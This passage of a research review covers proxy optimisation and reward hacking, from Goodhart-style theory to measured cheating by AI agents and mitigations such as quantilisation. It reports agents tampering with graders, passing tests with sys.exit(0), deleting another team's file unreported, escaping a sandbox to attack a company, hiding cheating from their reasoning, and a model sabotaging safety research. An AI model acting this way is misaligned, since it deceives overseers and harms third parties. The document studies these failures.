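Each extra unit of a feature therefore costs twice as much as the one before.

| State | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Good start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
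| Best feasible state | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Highest proxy score | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Maximising happiness makes things worse for an agent that starts at (3, 3) but slightly better for one that starts at (2, 2).

Compactness holds in this example. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would let it fall that far, even though happiness would rise only to 4.32 and true utility would be about −5.7. But beauty cannot fall below 0, so an agent that starts at (2, 2) does no harm. Neth concludes that Compactness is too weak in one way, because it shows only that optimisation would be disastrous if the minimums were low enough.

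It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states as before, so an agent that starts at (3, 3) and maximises happiness still ends up worse off. But every feasible state now has a utility above 0, however negative its beauty, so Compactness fails.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

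- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Optimisation drives all omitted features to their minimum. The final state is therefore not the best feasible one if Minimal Balance holds, and is worse than the starting state if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state includes beauty. Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3), because that state is worth more than 4.25 and no state without beauty is, but it does not hold for a start at (2, 2). Both conditions depend only on how true utility ranks the states, so a lower limit on utility does not affect whether they hold.

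Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department might do better by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers would make up for losing significance altogether. That is plausible for features that matter a great deal. However, Actual Balance assumes most of what a defender of the proxy would dispute, which is that no gain in the proxy can compensate for losing the omitted feature. Neither condition can be used to predict how soon true utility will fall, or whether it will rise first.

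### Proxy loss and a dilemma for decision theory

Neth measures the loss from using a proxy in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy, which is about 2.4 in the example. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state that maximises the proxy. It is 1.75 for a start at (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, for a start at (2, 2).

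Ideal proxy loss is also the most utility worth giving up to discover the true utility function and maximise that instead. If doing so would use up 3 units of utility in the example, the agent should use the proxy, even though it leaves out half of what matters.

These results create a dilemma for applying decision theory, which recommends maximising utility but does not supply the utility function. A broad function, which covers everything that matters, is too complicated for anyone to write down. People can write down a narrow one, such as income or GDP, but maximising it will eventually do harm if Actual Balance holds. Neth thinks this is a problem for any procedure that maximises a fixed function, including cost-benefit analysis and the metrics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Neth considers several remedies and finds serious problems with each.

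The dilemma is weaker when there are few options. A council that compares two bus routes only by cost and journey time leaves out other things residents value, but neither route is likely to reduce all of those to their minimum. Neth accepts that maximising a proxy can improve things in the short run, but thinks the danger is greater for AI systems because developers train them under heavy optimisation pressure and may use one system across the whole world.

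Neth also uses the model to defend people who "move the goalposts" when an AI system passes a test of intelligence. A test is a proxy for intelligence, so it makes sense to revise the test once a system can pass it without having the ability it was meant to measure.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

A proxy can include everything that matters but give some things the wrong weight. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain why optimising such a proxy may help at first and do harm later. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is then the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the reward for taking that action in that state.

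The frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. Each reward function corresponds to a direction within the shape. If the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is 0°, the two functions rank all policies identically. If the angle is below 90°, a step straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

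Suppose an agent divides ten hours between job A, job B and doing nothing. The proxy gives 2 points for each hour on A and 1 for each hour on B, but the true reward is 1 for A and 2 for B. The angle between the two is 60°. The agent raises the proxy by the steepest route:

| Stage | Hours on A | Hours on B | Idle hours | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
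| No idle time left | 7 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| Highest proxy reward | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first the agent spends its idle time on A, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. When the idle time runs out, the agent has reached a face of the shape and must change direction. It can then work more on A only by moving hours from B, and each hour moved adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward.

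Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow the steepest route. In larger problems, this route meets many faces and turns further from the proxy's direction as it goes on. True reward therefore becomes more likely to fall as optimisation pressure increases, though a fall is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

To find out how common this is, they ran simulations in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward in different proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, or about one in five, true reward rose to a peak and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. People do not design proxies by random mixing, so the rate for real proxies could be quite different.

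### A rule for stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall. It requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction

Distance here is measured within the shape of possible frequencies, and the length is that of the proxy's reward vector projected onto the same space. In terms of angles, training stops when its route is more than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction. Beyond that limit, the route would be more than 90° from some possible true reward within θ of the proxy, so continuing would lower that reward.

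In the ten-hour example, θ is 60°, so the limit is 30°. Turning idle time into work on A follows the proxy's direction exactly. Replacing work on B with work on A is a move 60° away from that direction, which is over the limit, so the agent stops at seven hours on A and three on B, where the true reward peaks at 13.

The rule is cautious because it guards against every true reward function that θ allows. Suppose the true reward function gave 1 for an hour on A and −1 for an hour on B. That reward function is also 60° from the proxy, so the agent would stop at the same point with a reward of 4, although continuing would have earned 10.

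In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true reward after a peak, but the average loss was between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The median loss was only about 0.1% in environments with randomly generated transitions, but over 40% in grids with a cliff to avoid. The guarantee also fails if the developer underestimates θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts judge the true reward directly, which may be expensive.

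### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy must convey about people's wishes before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. Scores under the true objective range from −1 to 1.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best average score that an agent can achieve without knowing anything about its environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot would probably fall over and do little harm. The "primordial value" is the best average score when a highly capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, and they assume that this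 would usually score close to 0. An agent that deliberately pursued the opposite of people's wishes could score even lower. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between the two baselines.

They then prove a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(threshold‖baseline)

An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest attainability of any outcome is p. The KL divergence is between two coin tosses, the first with a probability of heads equal to the safety threshold, and the second with a probability of heads equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

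The proxy has to work like a contingency plan that lists safe outcomes. If each outcome has a chance p of being possible, the agent will have to go through about 1/p of them to find one it can bring about. The KL term reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which increases as safe outcomes become rarer.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.001, the KL divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits. That is only half a gigabyte, but a person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so providing it would take at least 4 billion choices. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more. For a coding agent, one outcome is a complete record of everything it will observe, which might take terabytes to specify. The plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

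### Testing the assumptions

The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In reality, two futures that differ in a single sensor reading are usually about equally good. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but one group's value reveals nothing about another's. Here, p is the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given group.

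They argue that grouping does not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If 1,000 similar outcomes instead each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible, at least one would be possible 63% of the time, and the factor 1/p would fall from 1,000 to about 1.6. Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. An agent can almost always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running", but those outcomes are not all equally good, since the grid could keep running while something else people value is lost.

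The theorem also assumes that the range of possible outcomes reveals nothing about which outcomes people want. But people have shaped much of the world to suit themselves, so a capable agent could learn a good deal about what they want by studying it. The designer might then have to specify less.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance and that the agent finds the policy that exactly maximises it. It does not cover objectives that people revise as they watch the agent, or objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating a human. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that today's AI industry produces, but they acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then fix the system's parameters before deployment, so the deployed systems do not explicitly optimise such an objective.

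### Between ignorance and full optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, about agents that optimise a proxy only weakly. Such an agent starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then maximises the proxy reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from those policies, as in RLHF. The optimisation pressure, λ, is 1/β, where β is the weight on the penalty, so a weaker penalty means more pressure. With λ at 0, the agent achieves the contemporary value. The law is that however few bits the designer can supply, the agent can do better than the contemporary value with some proxy and some positive λ. It then also does better than a fully optimising agent whose proxy leads to catastrophe. The only other conditions are that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some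 starting policies can turn out better than others.

The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction, η, of the true reward plus independent random noise. Under slight optimisation pressure, λ, the noise favours good and bad policies equally on average, while the fraction of true reward favours good ones. As λ increases from 0, average true reward at first grows at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the starting policies.

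This gain can be very small. Suppose two starting policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, giving a variance of 0.01. If η is 0.1, a pressure of 0.1 raises the average from 0.5 to about 0.5001. In their abstract, Marklund and colleagues promise "valuable outcomes" from the right amount of constraint, but the theorem guarantees only some improvement and does not specify which λ to use.

The theorem also does not apply to every proxy. It uses a specially built proxy whose errors are independent of true value, whereas a proxy that omits a feature has errors that systematically favour the features it counts. In Neth's example, an agent that starts at the best feasible state can gain happiness only by giving up a greater amount of beauty, so even the slightest optimisation of the proxy lowers true utility.

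## How do proxy objectives fail in AI systems now?

Theory predicts that optimising a proxy can raise the true objective at first and then lower it. Testing this on a language model means measuring the true objective at many levels of optimisation pressure, which is expensive if people judge every answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used another model in place of human judges. The resulting curves remain the standard evidence on reward models, but most recent evidence is about agents that cheat on tasks.

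### Reward models under pressure

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured the results with the gold model.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

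best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and returns to its starting level of 0 at a divergence of 25. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

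Larger proxy models led to higher peak gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

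The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold standard was also a model. It may share errors with the proxies, which had the same architecture, and the experiment cannot show where people's verdicts differ from what they want. As an example of such a difference, Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the peak depends on the amount of data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

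√min(K, ln M)

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. Extra data helps slowly, since doubling the limit requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold score followed √ln M closely. However, ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the results support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support this exact formula. The theory explains why the gold score has a limit but not why it falls with further optimisation, because it assumes the best possible estimate of the reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate harder does no harm on average. The formula has not yet been tested with human preferences.

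### How often agents cheat

Success for a coding agent usually means passing automated tests, and an agent with access to files and the internet can sometimes pass them without doing the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often this happens. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

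*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
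| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but this imprecision cannot explain the gap between the best and worst models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

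Rates of cheating differ between tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to follow set rules while hacking into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to break the rules in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI considers its figures lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some attempts.

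*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. More than a third of the passes therefore came from tricks such as searching the internet for published solutions.

Cheating can also do damage outside a test. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their sandbox, the closed system meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

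It is much less clear how common cheating is in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness. These percentages are shares of reports, so they don't measure how often either behaviour occurs per task.

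### Why the rates differ

Reported cheating rates differ partly because researchers count cheating differently. Kouremetis contrasts his result with an audit by the US standards institute NIST, which found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the Cybench cybersecurity benchmark. He counted cheating as a share of successful runs, whereas NIST counted it as a share of all logs. NIST also cautions that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection more reliable by planting loopholes in tasks, so that a program can identify when an agent uses one.

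The wording of a task can also affect whether a model appears to cheat. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that he was testing its ability to play chess. It secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. Astra didn't use the engine in any of the next five games, and lost. Some of what testers call cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of unclear instructions, though the model had also not mentioned the engine in its final reports.

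Clear instructions do not always prevent cheating. In Kouremetis's study, explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with a warning than without one.

Agents also learn from one another's records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% still cheated if an AI reviewer had rejected it. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Cheating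 rates measured on isolated agents may therefore be far too low for teams.

These factors cannot explain why models differ so much on the same test. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that training methods have a large influence on cheating. Gray Swan's results fit this, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Developers have not published enough about their training to show which methods caused these differences.

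### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Claude's training. They chose tasks with graders that could be exploited. One trick was to call sys.exit(0), which ends a program and signals success, so the tests appeared to pass.

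As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with fictional attackers and, in 12% of trials, tried to sabotage safety research. When asked to build a tool for detecting misalignment, it produced a weaker one, probably to avoid detection, according to The Decoder. After RLHF, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in programming tasks.

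Strictly forbidding cheating during training made the other misbehaviour more likely. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, made it less likely and almost completely removed the blatant misalignment. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic already uses this method to train Claude.

A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to act like someone who breaks rules, while a model that cheats with permission does not. But inoculation does not fix the proxy, because a model with permission to cheat still earns reward without doing the task.

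The study shows that cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but not how often it does in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and selected the vulnerable tasks. Anthropic said that its standard safety tests could still detect the misbehaviour.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Proxies also fail outside programming. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. They based the reward only on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the response, regardless of whether the model answered correctly or at all.

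| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

It is unclear whether the model became better or worse at law. Its accuracy fell because it stopped giving answers, and the 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, too few to show a clear improvement.

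Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that never answering is an optimal response to their proxy. The proof is weaker than it sounds, because the proxy gives the same score to any two responses with the same length, jargon and citations, whether or not they contain an answer. Answering lowers the score only if it makes the response shorter or takes up space that jargon or citations could have filled.

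The limit on response length probably explains much of the result. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the answer had to come last. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than would fit, so the model often reached the limit before answering. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge they cannot yet distinguish this effect from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer. In either case, the result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, with tokens as the limited resource and the answer as the feature the proxy omits.

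### Flawed measures, learned goals and lack of skill

Training strengthened whatever scored well on a flawed measure, so the legal model did not need a goal of pleasing its grader. A model might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The paper distinguishes it from reward hacking because a model can cheat out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well when good behaviour earns reward.

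Researchers measure reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims. One copy learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the "grader gap" is the difference between how often they use comprehensions. If the first uses them 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap.

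Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The late version's honesty also depended strongly on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool, then either break the promise or admit it could not finish the task.

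As a check, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The difference is in the expected direction, but a sizeable gap does not prove that a model has learned to cheat.

Lack of skill is a third explanation for a bad result. A model that misunderstands a task or cannot do it will also fail to deliver what people want, but its mistakes need not raise its score. Hoang's chess games show how a flawed measure can hide a lack of skill. Astra seemed to play superbly with the engine but lost every game without it.

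The evidence supports some parts of the theory better than others. The reward-model curves confirm that optimisation can make a true score rise and then fall. Selection on noise also occurs, sometimes deliberately. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, describes a model that reran the same code until it got a good measurement, noting "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement".

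A test of the theorems about heavy tails has to measure how true value changes as optimisation pressure rises. Cheating rates don't measure this, and neither does AISI's finding about capability, since a more capable model has not necessarily had more training against a flawed proxy. Højmark and colleagues come closer because they follow one model through training, but they measure what the model aims at rather than how much true value it loses.

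Adversarial failure has become more relevant since 2022, when Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for it. In July 2026, agents looked for ways to deceive a scorer.

### Fewer failures or less visible ones?

Some evidence suggests that better training and tests are reducing the problem. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tracker. When Anthropic analysed security incidents involving its models, it found that biased reasoning had decreased across successive production models, and suggested that newer training environments were responsible. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation group METR, includes cases of deception but none in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

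Others worry that the remaining failures are harder to detect. AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning and, when asked afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time. Kouremetis found that warnings shifted cheating from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Anthropic's checks before release also failed to reveal how severe the misalignment behind its incidents was. In three of these, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a test environment was set up wrongly, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

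A central disagreement is how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 monitor about 1,600 records of AI agents doing alignment research, and the monitor found attempted cheating in 2.4% of them. The company is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its reasoning. AISI's results for the earlier Opus 4.7 are less encouraging, because that model rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules.

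Both views could be right, because cheating can become rarer while the remaining cases become harder to find. A low cheating rate on Gray Swan's test is good evidence about work that resembles the test, but weaker evidence about unmonitored work, because a model that behaves well only when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour would also score well. Højmark and colleagues found that the behaviour of a model without safety training depended on what it expected a grader to reward, but their experiment does not show how much of this dependence remains in released models.

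## What limits the damage from an imperfect objective or self-model?

Tests will miss some failures, so developers also need ways to limit the harm those failures cause. Most of these methods either optimise the proxy less strongly or optimise it only where it is likely to be right. Each relies on something else that may also be wrong, such as a record of past behaviour or a human judge.

### Choosing at random from the best options

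Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, picks a good option at random instead of the highest-scoring one. MIRI's announcement of the paper motivates the idea with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective includes no penalty for causing a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it comes close to full optimisation.

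Let D(a) be the chance that the base picks option a, S(a) the chance that the quantiliser picks it, and c(a) its hidden cost, meaning any harm that the proxy does not count. The quantiliser drops everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so S(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Multiplying by the hidden cost, which is never negative, and adding up over all options gives

Σ S(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

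The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 100 times when q = 0.01. If one human trade in a million would crash the market, the quantiliser picks such a trade at most once in 10,000 times, whereas a full optimiser might pick one every time. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if you don't trust any particular apple.

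Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it makes no option more than n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.01, but on average its choice beats 99% of the base options, while the quantiliser's choice beats 99.5%.

The bound assumes that the proxy never leaves out a benefit. Suppose 99% of the base options have a hidden benefit of 1, and the 1% with the highest proxy scores have a hidden cost of 99. The hidden effects average zero across the base distribution, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a quantiliser with q = 0.01 loses 99 every time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilisation has no guarantee if hidden benefits have no upper limit.

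The bound also weakens over repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the base takes each with a chance of one in 1,000. The base causes the disaster once in a billion attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could raise each chance to one in ten and cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. That is 100³, or a million, times as often. The agent could instead quantilise once over whole plans, which keeps the factor at 100, but then it can pick only from the top 1% of the plans people would have made, however long the task is.

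An unsafe base distribution is a more fundamental problem. If 1% of the base options are harmful and all of them score highly, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may choose only harmful options. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious source, but it may be safe only because of what the humans know. The expert trader never lost money, but a quantiliser that copied the expert's trades and lacked the expert's knowledge would often lose money. It is also unclear how to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could adjust such a threshold as it learns.

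Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, and the fully optimised agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers did better than full optimisation, which exploited the proxy in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only task where the guarantee applied.

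*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly isn't worthwhile because it restricts all of an agent's planning and so reduces performance too much. By contrast, Marklund and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes can avoid catastrophe only if its capabilities are limited. Both could be right, and developers would then have to give up such objectives.

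### Scoring options cautiously

A pessimistic agent values each option at the low end of its plausible range. One way to do this is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and use a lower confidence bound:

cautious score = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores

Suppose five models give one answer scores of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, and another answer 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11. The second has the higher average, 7 against 6, but its standard deviation is 4.2 against 0.7. With k = 1, subtracting one standard deviation from each average gives cautious scores of 5.3 for the first answer and 2.8 for the second, so the agent picks the first. This method catches errors that differ from model to model, such as those from training on different samples of data.

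Comparing several models' scores does not catch errors that the models share. If they all learned from raters who liked a confident tone, they may all give 9 to a confident wrong answer, and their agreement will look like certainty. Averaging has the same weakness. With ten equally good options and one noisy model, the highest score is 1.54 too high on average. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts this to 0.69. If the models share half of their error variance, it falls only to 1.19, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1.09.

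Similar models are likely to share errors, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites evidence that these correlated errors can undermine oversight. Neth adds that every proxy in a set can miss the same feature if nobody can measure it, as ten measures of happiness would all leave out beauty.

Pessimism also has drawbacks, such as leading an agent with an accurate self-forecast to choose badly. The overconfident agent that put off its job would have had to deduct more than 30 percentage points from its 90% forecast to choose correctly. The same deduction would make an agent with an accurate 80% forecast do the job at once, although deferring it was the better choice.

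### Staying where the proxy was right

Developers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. A reward function counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the states and actions produced by a reference policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes a policy that improves on the reference policy by less than hoped, and one optimised for a function that was never related to the goal.

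In the traffic example, the true objective is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But self-driving cars optimised for average speed learn to block the slip roads onto a motorway, so traffic already on the motorway moves quickly while cars on the slip roads wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward. If r is the correlation under the reference policy, and gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

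true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. For each pair of state and action, the new frequency is squared and divided by the old one, and χ² is the sum of these values minus 1. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. A proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain, because it is less than 0.6. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

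The condition for this guarantee is hard to meet. For a quantiliser with q = 0.01, χ² is 99. In a one-step task with normally distributed proxy scores, the quantiliser's proxy gain would be about 2.67, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if r is above about 0.96.

The KL penalty in RLHF usually compares the actions that two policies would take in the same state, not how often they reach each state. Small differences in action can add up over many steps. Suppose that at each step the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of leaving a safe state for good, and the new policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence between their actions in that state is only 0.014, but after 100 steps the new policy has a 63% chance of having left, compared with 10% for the reference.

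Laidlaw and colleagues show that an agent can act much like a reference policy and still produce very different outcomes. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly smaller doses than the reference policy moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers also prove that almost no penalty on differences in actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that writes a single response, penalising differences in actions is equivalent to penalising differences in the states visited, but the two penalties are likely to differ for agents that use tools over many steps.

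The χ² divergence also penalises unfamiliar behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. The policy that exploited heavy-tailed rewards by producing extreme ones 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

The table gives the true reward in four of Laidlaw and colleagues' five test environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

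| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
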